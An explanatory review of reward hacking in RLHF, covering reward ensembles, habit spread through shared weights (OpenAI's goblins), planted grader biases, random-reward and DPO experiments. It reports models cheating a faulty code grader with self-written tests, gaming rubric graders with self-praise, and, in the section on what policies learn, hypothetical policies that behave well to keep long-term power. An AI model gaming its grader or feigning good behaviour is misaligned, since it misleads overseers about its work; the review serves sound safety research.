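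*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that staying close to the base policy also limits how much the policy can learn. It proposes penalising large gradients instead, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the policy changes slightly. The paper argues that the reward model tends to be more accurate for such policies.

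### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of models n grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would earn from the average of all reward models that the same procedure could produce. The error shrinks like 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore solves the problem if that average equals the true reward, but it keeps any mistake that all the models share.

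Ensembles should therefore help when the feature a reward model learns depends on chance, as in the grid-world tasks where only some random seeds produced the wrong goal. Combining reward models built on Llama and Gemma might partly cancel the values that each inherits from pretraining. But every reward model in the length example learns the same 0.99 from the same labels, so averaging them still gives 0.99.

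In experiments, combining several reward models or judges has not eliminated reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models on human preference data, including some whose members were pretrained separately. The ensembles reduced reward hacking, but every member failed to penalise several of the hacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgement of several language models. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while accuracy on GSM8K fell.

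### New labels where the policy is heading

Repairing the reward itself takes new information. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to use a limited number of trusted labels to correct a reward model before optimisation, including which responses to label. The other common approach is to repeat labelling and training in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b · d · log k to the final gold score.

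The length example shows why it matters which responses labellers compare. In the base policy's answers, length is unrelated to correctness, so if labellers compared pairs of those answers, the longer one would win half the time, and even a reward model that can't judge correctness would learn to give length no weight. About 42 per cent of randomly drawn pairs would contain one long and one short answer. After training at β = 0.1, only about one pair in 4,300 would, so labels on the new policy's responses would contain almost no evidence about length.

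## How a rewarded habit spreads beyond where it was rewarded

The covariance formula applies to one prompt at a time, but a real policy uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that makes a phrase more likely in one answer can therefore make it more likely in others, including answers that the reward model never scored.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known formula for this effect. If training takes very small steps on the average reward over N prompts, without a KL penalty, the log-probability of response y to prompt x changes at the rate

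(1/N) Σ Cov[r(x′, y′), K(x, y; x′, y′)], summed over all training prompts x′

The covariance is over responses y′ sampled from the current policy for prompt x′. K measures how much a training step that makes y′ more likely for x′ also makes y more likely for x. The term with x′ = x is the effect of training on x itself. The other terms would be zero if the policy had separate weights for each prompt.

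Rewards on other prompts can suppress a response as well as promote it. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, using a grading program that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. At the start, about 13 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong, and the ideal theory predicts that this share stays the same. When each problem had a different wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5 per cent, because the program rejected each wrong answer on the other 63 problems, which made the model less likely to give it. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16 per cent on average, with wide variation between runs, and a higher learning rate raised it by about 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared the error made no difference.

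Most graders neither reward nor penalise a favourite word, unlike a wrong sum. Prompts where the word doesn't affect the reward contribute roughly nothing to the formula, so if one small part of training rewards the word, its use can spread to those prompts with nothing there to counteract it.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of this kind. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, but OpenAI and its users noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

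A second analysis found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

That comparison alone does not show that the reward caused the difference. Selecting the Nerdy personality adds an instruction to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might lead the model to mention goblins even without special training. People who choose that personality may also ask different questions.

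OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. Because the comparison held the task fixed, this is evidence of a positive reward gap, which is enough to make a trait more common under weak optimisation.

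The gap is still not an average treatment effect, because responses with goblins may have been more playful overall and the reward may have favoured playfulness. Replacing the goblin with a duller metaphor and scoring the response again would show whether the reward favoured the goblin itself or the playfulness of the rest of the response. OpenAI also does not say whether the reward came from a model fitted to human preferences or from a language model applying a written description of the style, so the fault may not have started with preference labels.

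A third of the mentions came from outside Nerdy, where OpenAI had not applied this reward. To find out why, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. Shared weights could produce this pattern if training raised the word's log-probability by the same amount in both conditions. For a rare word, that multiplies its frequency by the same factor, whether it starts at one in a hundred responses or one in ten thousand.

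OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. This is the most plausible explanation, but both measurements come from the same training process. Any other reward or data that favoured goblins would have raised both. Settling the question would take two training runs that differ only in the Nerdy reward.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples containing these words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It attributes the spread to a feedback loop. Some rewarded playful responses mention these creatures, the model then mentions them more often, and developers reuse its responses as fine-tuning data.

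The search shows that the habit could have passed through the data, but not how much of the habit came that way. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its own reinforcement learning may also have included the faulty reward.

The remedies don't help distinguish between these routes either. Retiring Nerdy in mid-March reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it changed the instructions in users' conversations, not the trained model. In training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and also filtered creature words out of the data, so if a later model stops mentioning goblins, nobody will know which change was responsible. GPT-5.5 had already been through training, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit in Codex.

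### When a habit stays where it was learned

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to produce the same spread in small open models. They fine-tuned models under a single system prompt on answers that always mentioned a goblin, then tested them under other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy instruction, the habit mostly did not spread, and the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

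The habit spread much further when the model had first learned it without a system prompt. The table shows the share of responses that mention goblins, averaged over three training prompts.

| Training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First without, then with | 72.8% | 68.0% |

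Most of the 68.0 per cent was already present after the first stage. The second stage added about 22 points under prompts that it never used, whereas the same training on a fresh model produced almost no goblins under those prompts. This fits OpenAI's loop well. Fine-tuning a general model on leftover Nerdy responses would resemble the first stage, and later training under a personality prompt could spread the habit further.

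Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona which influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that a learned habit spreads if training changes this persona but stays local if training changes only a more distant one. They measured the distance between personas by comparing the network's internal activations under different prompts. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits learned under prompts further from the default tended to spread less, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

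These were fixed examples, and training with a reward can have different effects. In the same paper, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader accepted any solution that came with its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. The system prompt during training described an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated on 49.8 per cent of problems under that prompt, 41.8 per cent with no system prompt and 53.6 per cent under a prompt that forbade reward hacking. It had never cheated before training. Every problem mentioned the test function, so the model could always cheat, and only the system prompt differed.

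Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that applied only to the model's behaviour without a system prompt. Cheating fell to 0.2 per cent or less under every prompt tested, and most of the gain in accuracy remained. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating but removed much of that gain. Because cheating fell to this level even under the training prompt, the new penalty probably kept the policy from ever discovering how to cheat.

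### A preference for option A

A habit can spread this way even when the reward contains no error. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They trained language models on these questions with reinforcement learning, rewarding the correct letter and the required format. They also trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

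On 135 new problems with shuffled options, the control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B was right about 67 per cent of the time and chose A 33 per cent of the time. The version trained on the biased questions was right 26 per cent of the time, close to chance, and chose A 99 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1-8B changed almost as much, but the larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy.

Some models could still do the mathematics. In one response, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. A language model acting as judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66 per cent of that model's responses. A stricter check, which compared only the final number in the reasoning, found this in 19 per cent.

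The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 27 per cent of the time after shuffled training and 77 per cent of the time after biased training. The ideal theory predicts no difference, because these questions were not used in training.

Mishra and colleagues then asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it in 84 per cent of 50 samples. When the researchers swapped the two options, it chose killing in none. The original model and the control chose killing at most 4 per cent of the time in either position. Because the swap changed only the position of the options, it rules out a preference for the harmful option as the explanation.

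This result comes from a single prompt, and most of the larger models hardly ever chose the harmful option. Where the habit did appear, it persisted. After 200 further training steps on shuffled mathematics questions, the same model still chose killing 70 per cent of the time when that was option A.

The researchers placed the answers themselves, so the training had no confounder in the strict sense, although the title calls it "position-confounded". The data lacked overlap, because the correct answer was never at B, C or D. The correlation was in the questions, not in the grader, which would have rewarded B if the correct answer had been moved there. Researchers look for biases in reward models by editing responses and rescoring them, but that test would have found nothing wrong here. A reward model can be counterfactually invariant to a feature and still teach it to the policy if the training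 prompts never separate that feature from what the reward is meant to measure.

### Outputs that return as training data

The goblin loop ran through supervised fine-tuning, but the policy's responses can also be used to make new preference pairs. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) followed this process over four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model. In each round, the model answered 5,000 new prompts twice, a judge chose the better answer to each, and the model trained on the resulting pairs with DPO.

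GPT-4o identified the most prominent quality of each answer, such as conciseness or vividness, and the mix of qualities moved further from the starting mix over the rounds. Answers averaged 1,409 characters before the first round. After the fourth, they averaged 1,709 when a separate reward model did the judging and 2,412 when the judgements came from the policy's own probabilities. Some of the drift was probably improvement, because length-controlled win rates rose in both cases. But both versions became worse at preferring the honest or harmless answer in a set of human-labelled comparisons.

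The proposed remedy assigns each new prompt a quality, in proportions that match the original preference data, and asks for that quality in the system prompt. After four rounds, answers averaged 1,187 characters and the win rate was the highest of the three. The remedy prevents a small bias from growing, but it also preserves any bias in the original labels. If those labels favoured vividness for bad reasons, every later round would favour it to the same degree.

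The feedback loop is most direct when the policy supplies its own reward during training. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied systems that sample several answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. Suppose 70 per cent of the samples agree on a wrong answer, 20 per cent are right and 10 per cent give some other wrong answer. The method rewards the 70 per cent and withholds reward from the 20 per cent, so nine out of ten rewards are mistaken. Training on these rewards makes the most common wrong answer even more common.

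To find out what causes the damage, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic with true rewards that they had corrupted in controlled ways. More errors lowered the accuracy the model could reach, and enough of them made training collapse. With the number of errors held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tying the rewards to the policy's current majority answer helped when that answer was correct and reinforced the mistake when it was wrong. Letting several different policies vote weakened this feedback loop, and accuracy came within 3.6 per cent of that achieved by training on verified answers.

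A frozen reward model avoids the worst of this because its errors do not change with the policy's during a run, though the two may share some errors from the start. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh responses reduces over-optimisation only with certain choices about how to update the model and which data to carry over.

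### What the policy learns from reward

Researchers disagree about what a policy has learned when it carries a habit into new situations. It may have learned to pursue reward itself, and so produce whatever it predicts will score well. It may have learned to pursue something that accompanied reward in training, such as length. Or reward may have strengthened separate habits, each of which appears in situations like those where it was rewarded.

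Turner (2022) argues against the first view in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were about trash. The robot was not acting on thoughts about the button, so the update does not strengthen any.

Turner argues that when training selects for high reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Turner is replying to the common objection that selecting for policies that get high reward should produce policies that want reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. Turner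 expects an agent to come to value something that accompanied reward in the past before it could value reward for its own sake, though it might also acquire a weaker interest in reward.

The essay covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, but Turner had not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, as it usually does in RLHF. This could matter a great deal, because a pretrained model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders. It may therefore reason about them from the first step of RLHF, and reinforcement could then strengthen that reasoning.

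The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* relays the writer gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The dispute is partly about wording, since an algorithm can be designed to maximise reward while the policy it produces aims at something else.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, argues that a motive gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes is reinforced. A policy that wants reward, one that wants long-term power and behaves well to keep its influence, and one with a suitable patchwork of narrow motives could all earn the maximum reinforcement. Which of them emerges therefore depends on more than behaviour in training, including what the model learned in pretraining and which motives are simplest for the network to represent.

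The essay gives one reason to doubt the patchwork of narrow motives. On an unfamiliar task, an AI may know what would score well but have no habit that produces it, in which case training strengthens more general motives. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motive for each may be enough. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

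The views make different predictions once the correlation with reward breaks. Suppose a policy trained on a reward model that favoured long answers, and a user now says, truthfully, that a new grader marks answers down for length:

- A policy that pursues reward will write short answers as soon as it believes the user.
- A policy that pursues length will keep writing long answers, and will find new ways to lengthen them if the usual ones are unavailable.
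- A policy with a set of habits will add its usual openings and summaries wherever a prompt resembles those in training, and may be brief elsewhere.

They also differ in what happens after the reward model is corrected. A policy that pursues reward and knows about the correction should change quickly. The other two would keep the trait until further training removed it, and habits might persist on any kind of prompt the new training left out.

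The goblins fit the first view poorly. The faulty reward did not apply outside Nerdy, so a policy seeking reward had no obvious reason to mention goblins there, unless it could not tell which prompts were rewarded. The preference for option A is harder to interpret. It looks like a habit, especially when the model has just worked out that the answer is D, but a policy that had concluded that the grader accepts A would also choose it. Telling the models that the answer key was now shuffled, and checking whether they stopped choosing A, would help to distinguish habit from reward-seeking.

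Work on goal misgeneralisation supports the second view, at least for simple agents. In the standard example, which Mishra and colleagues compare with their own, an agent learns to play a video game in which a coin is always at the end of the level. When researchers move the coin, the agent still runs skilfully to the end.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined such preferences more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often unfamiliar ones, and recorded which it reached first. Giving each object a single score, as in the Bradley-Terry model, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of held-out pairs. Preferences this consistent look more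 like the pursuit of certain features than a set of unrelated habits. But the agents were small image-processing networks that had never read about reward, so the results do not establish what a language model would learn.

The agents usually gave more weight to shape than to colour, although the reward didn't favour either. Preferences from the first stage often lasted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore leave an agent with quite different preferences, even though it was rewarded for finding the same two objects.

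## Testing whether the reward model caused a behaviour

To find out whether a reward model gave a policy some trait, researchers need to know how the policy would have turned out under a different reward. Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, the training prompts and the reinforcement learning algorithm can all produce the same trait, and in a finished model they have all had their effect. The most direct test trains the policy twice from the same starting point, with the same prompts and settings, and changes only the reward. If T is the share of responses with the trait, the effect of reward r compared with reward r′ is

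E[T | do(reward = r)] − E[T | do(reward = r′)]

The average is over repeated training runs because two runs with the same reward can end differently. The result depends on the comparison reward, r′. For example, training on a reward model might produce many more headings than training on a reward that penalises them, but no more than training on a random reward.

Editing responses and rescoring them shows only that a reward model favours a trait, not that the policy learned the trait from it. Designs that involve training a policy differ in what they change:

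| Design | What changes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the policy before and after training | Everything that training involves | Whether the reward, the prompts or the algorithm was responsible |
| Plant a bias | One known bonus in the reward | Whether a trait in another model arose the same way |
| Randomise whole pipelines | The data assigned to each pipeline | Which stage carried the effect |
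| Replace the reward | Everything the reward measures | Which part of the original reward mattered |
| Train on the labels directly | The reward model, the algorithm and usually the responses | Which of these made the difference |

### Planting a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a larger language model that graded its answers against written criteria. A second grader checked each answer for one superficial feature, and the policy received

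reward = clean score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. The clean score runs from 0 to 1, so the feature is worth half of full marks.

The researchers planted four biases, one per run, in both an instruction-following task and a health question-answering task. The biases favoured particular words or phrases (such as "feel free"), a polite closing, praise of the answer itself, or a rigid format. The table gives the training step at which hacking began. Hacking counted as having begun once the planted bonus had pushed the reward well above the clean score and the favoured feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

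| Planted bias | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Polite closing | No hacking | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| Rigid format | 301 | No hacking |

In the six runs with hacking, the reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that in the other two runs the behaviour was too rare for the policy to find. Answers in the instruction-following task seldom end with a polite closing, and answers to complex medical questions seldom follow a rigid format. The covariance formula supports this explanation, because a trait that never appears in the sampled responses has zero covariance with the reward.

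The explanation that the feature was too rare is still a conjecture. To test it, researchers could fine-tune the policy until a few per cent of its answers had the missing feature, then plant the same bias in the reward again. If the policy still did not exploit the bias, rarity would not be the reason. Either way, the two runs show that a policy can lack a trait even though its reward favours it.

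Wang, Hao and colleagues also measured how each feature related to quality during the first 60 steps, dividing the odds that the feature appeared in a good answer by the odds that it appeared in any other answer. Hacking tended to begin later when this ratio was lower. The ratio for self-praise, the slowest bias to develop, was 0.53 in one task and 0.57 in the other, compared with 1.02 for the polite closing.

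A simple explanation is that a feature more common in bad answers loses part of its bonus, because the reward gap for a planted feature is 0.5 plus the difference in mean clean score between answers with and without it. But there were only six runs, and the features also differed in how common they were at the start.

If the bonus is the cause, a larger bonus should usually have a larger effect. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the favoured phrase in the health task reached a 20 per cent share after 139, 93 and 80 steps. The rigid format took 171, 171 and 169 steps. The researchers attribute this lack of change to the format's difficulty, because Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66 per cent of attempts even when asked directly, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. But the number of steps would also stay the same if something other than the bonus were making the format more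 common. Measuring how often the format appears in a run with no bonus would help to separate the two explanations.

The researchers used runs without a bonus to measure the loss of other abilities. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training on the clean score alone. The three policies that had hacked the instruction-following task scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the hacking policies scored between 36.1 and 44.4. The self-praise policy scored lowest on both tests.

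On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, one self-praising policy beat its clean counterpart 10.5 to 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect the judge shares some of the preferences they planted. If so, a developer relying on such a benchmark could mistake the planted habit for an improvement.

These experiments show that a biased grader is enough to produce a habit, but not that self-praise in some other model came from its grader. Biases in real graders are mixed together and probably smaller than half the maximum score. The experiments also seem to use only one run per setting, so they do not measure how much results vary by chance between runs.

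### Randomising the whole pipeline

Some companies promise not to train on documents that users upload. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) wanted to give outsiders a way to check. For each of two datasets, they trained 50 policies with the documents that the questions referred to and 50 without them.

In one method, an auditor hides a marker in some documents and adds an instruction to the question to include an unusual string (such as 11 random capital letters) if the marker is present. The auditor then gives better ratings to answers that contain the string. In the experiments, marked documents made up 1 per cent of the data. Simulated raters approved of better answers 60 per cent of the time and worse ones 40 per cent. For marked documents, including the string raised the chance of approval by up to 10 percentage points, and omitting it lowered the chance by as much.

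In half the pipelines, both the reward model and the policy trained with the documents. In the other half, neither did. Each pipeline had its own random seed and its own division of the documents. The researchers then measured two things on documents kept out of training:

- Reward bias: how much higher the reward model scored an answer containing the string when the marker was present. This was 0.48 for question answering and 0.53 for meeting summaries, and close to zero for a reward model trained without the documents.
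- Policy bias: how much the marker raised the log-probability of the string. This was about 0.08 and 0.12, which makes the string 8 and 13 per cent more likely.

An effect this small would be hard to trust from one pair of runs, so the researchers compared 50 exposed policies with 50 unexposed ones. A threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the unexposed policies flagged 67 per cent of the exposed ones in question answering and 60 per cent in summarisation. When the researchers left out the planted examples, the two groups were nearly indistinguishable, so access to documents alone cannot explain the difference.

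The exposed policies differed in two ways, so randomisation does not isolate the effect of the reward model here. They were trained with a biased reward model, and they were also trained on prompts containing the marker and the instruction. Training on those prompts might have taught them to follow the instruction even with an unbiased reward. Two more groups of policies would separate these causes, one trained on marked prompts with an unbiased reward model and the other on unmarked prompts with a biased one.

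### Does reinforcement learning weaken a bias or amplify it?

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz divide the policy bias by the reward bias, which gives 17 and 23 per cent, and conclude that reinforcement learning weakens reward biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since the frequency of the planted habit rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps of the onset in five of their six hacking runs.

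The ratio cannot show whether the reward model caused the behaviour, because it divides a difference in log-probability by a difference in reward. In the ideal policy, a reward advantage of Δr raises a response's log-odds by Δr/β. The ratio is therefore 1/β, which a developer can make as large or small as they like by changing the KL penalty. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz set β to 0.04 for GRPO and 0.01 for PPO. With a reward advantage of 0.48, the log-odds of the string should eventually rise by about 12 under GRPO and 48 under PPO, but the observed change was 0.08.

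Short training is a more likely reason for the weakening than the KL penalty, which the researchers suggest as the cause. A penalty this small would allow a far larger change. Each policy made a single pass through its data, and only 1 per cent of the examples carried the marker. A policy that seldom writes the string also gives the algorithm few chances to reinforce it. The figure of 12 is rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, but rescaling is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

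The reward bias is also an imperfect measure of what drives training, because it compares the same answer under two prompts, while reinforcement learning depends on how different answers to one prompt compare. If the marker raised every answer's score by 0.48, the reward bias would be 0.48, but that increase would not train the policy to write the string. The researchers adjusted the simulated ratings to keep the averages for marked and unmarked documents close, which reduces this problem.

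The reward models seem to have fully learned the planted preference. Raising a rater's approval from 60 to 70 per cent, or from 40 to 50, increases its log-odds by 0.41 to 0.44. The reward biases of 0.48 and 0.53 are slightly larger, so most of the weakening must have happened after the reward model.

A better test would plant one bias in the reward model, vary β and the length of training, and record the log-odds of the habit throughout. If the ideal theory is roughly right, the ratio of the change in log-odds to the planted reward difference will start at zero and climb towards 1/β. The same reward model would then seem to have little influence in a short run and an exaggerated influence in a long run with a small β.

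### Rewarding length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the learned reward with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen target length. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets, WebGPT (questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions with labels based on upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with synthetic labels).

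The table gives each method's win rate against the fine-tuned model that training started from, as judged by language models, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The method in the last row uses no reinforcement learning and picks the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
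| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The reward in the second row contained no information about helpfulness, yet it did about as well as the reward model in the first row. The first row is therefore only weak evidence that the reward model learned what people find helpful.

The judges' preference for longer answers does not fully explain this. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers were longer than those from the policy trained for length, but they won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the policy away from repetitive padding and towards more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate of the policy trained for length fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD.

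Policies with equal win rates can still behave differently. On WebGPT, the learned reward increased the length of answers from 100 tokens to 230, while the length reward increased it only to 118. The control therefore weakens the case for attributing the win rate to the reward model, but it does not show that the two rewards produced the same behaviour.

Singhal and colleagues also changed one stage of the pipeline at a time. Tripling the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120. But in every variant where training succeeded, answers were still longer than the fine-tuned model's, so they looked for the main cause in the reward model. They balanced the WebGPT preference data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5 to 52.6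 per cent. Balancing the RLCD data lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62.

The WebGPT result shows that the labels can create a correlation between reward and length. RLCD suggests that a simple imbalance in length is not the only source. The models are small and date from 2023, and the effects may not be the same size in current models, but the control is still useful.

### Rewarding at random

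A random reward doesn't depend on the response, so it has zero covariance with every trait, and the ideal theory predicts no systematic change in the policy. However, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematical problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

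Training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with random rewards. A comparison of the model before and after training would credit the correct rewards with the whole gain. The result depended heavily on the starting model, because random rewards often produced no gains with Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the way the GRPO algorithm limits how far a single update can raise a token's probability, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 1 per cent reaches the limit at 1.2 per cent, but one at 90 per cent can never reach it, because 1.2 times 90 per cent is more than 100 per cent. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but the limit cuts off more of the increases for rare tokens, so the policy drifts towards what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons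 by writing code that it does not run, which seems to help it with mathematics. The frequency of this habit rose from 65 to over 90 per cent.

Other researchers dispute this account because some of the test problems may have been in the model's pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that when given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards makes the model retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

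Contamination may not be the whole explanation either. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found gains from random rewards in some Llama and QwQ models too. They calculate that the limit on updates is too weak a signal to teach the model anything directly. Instead, it makes the policy's output less varied, which only sometimes helps. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

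Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team found an irrelevant prompt that, without any training, improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4 per cent over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. If the starting prompt suits a model badly, almost any training that gets the model to answer in the expected form will look like progress in mathematics.

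*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting model more carefully. It describes two models trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. One changed more than the other, and that difference must come from the models themselves. *Checking the Checkers* treats the wider dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on updates. It also warns that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

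These experiments concern mathematics, where developers can check the answers, but a similar control would work for a learned reward. Before every update, researchers could shuffle the reward model's scores among the responses to each prompt. This would break the link between a response and its score while keeping the prompts, algorithm, starting policy and spread of scores the same. If headings became as common with shuffled scores as with real ones, the reward model's preference for headings would not be needed to explain them. If they became common only with the real scores, the cause would be which responses the reward model scored highly. Repeating the comparison on several base models would guard against a quirk like Qwen's.

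### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) offers only a limited test of whether a reward model caused a habit. DPO uses no separate reward model, so a habit that appears under it cannot have come from one. But its loss fits an implicit reward to the preference data, defined by the policy's probabilities relative to a reference model, so the habit could still have come from reward learning.

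DPO starts from the formula for the ideal policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)) + β log Z(x)

Any policy π therefore corresponds to an implicit reward. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the usual preference loss gives

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ given x) / π₀(y⁺ given x)) − β log(π(y⁻ given x) / π₀(y⁻ given x)))

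This is the reward model's loss with the policy's log-ratios in place of the scores, so any feature that helps predict the chosen response still lowers it.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the policy's network can measure length but not correctness. DPO then fits the same 0.99-point reward for length, so at any given β the share of long answers rises exactly as it did in the ideal policy with a separate reward model. A habit that appears under both methods therefore suggests that the labels are a source, but the reward model may still have passed the habit on in the RLHF run.

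Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, measured how strongly DPO keeps such features and how far extra labels can remove them. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, in which the safe one was always preferred. They added emojis to both responses, usually more to the safe one in training and fewer to it in testing. They also reused the hotel task, in which irrelevant details predicted the better hotel in training and the worse one in testing.

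To weaken the link to an irrelevant feature, the researchers added ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in that feature. In the emoji task, a tie paired a safe response containing emojis with the same response without them. With 500 ties chosen at random, the model favoured the safe response in only 59.3 per cent of test pairs, not far above guessing. It favoured the better hotel in 74.6 per cent.

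Some ties are more useful than others. The derivative of the loss on a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses, so a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. Choosing the 500 ties with the largest reward differences raised accuracy to 68.4 per cent for emojis and 92.1 per cent for hotels.

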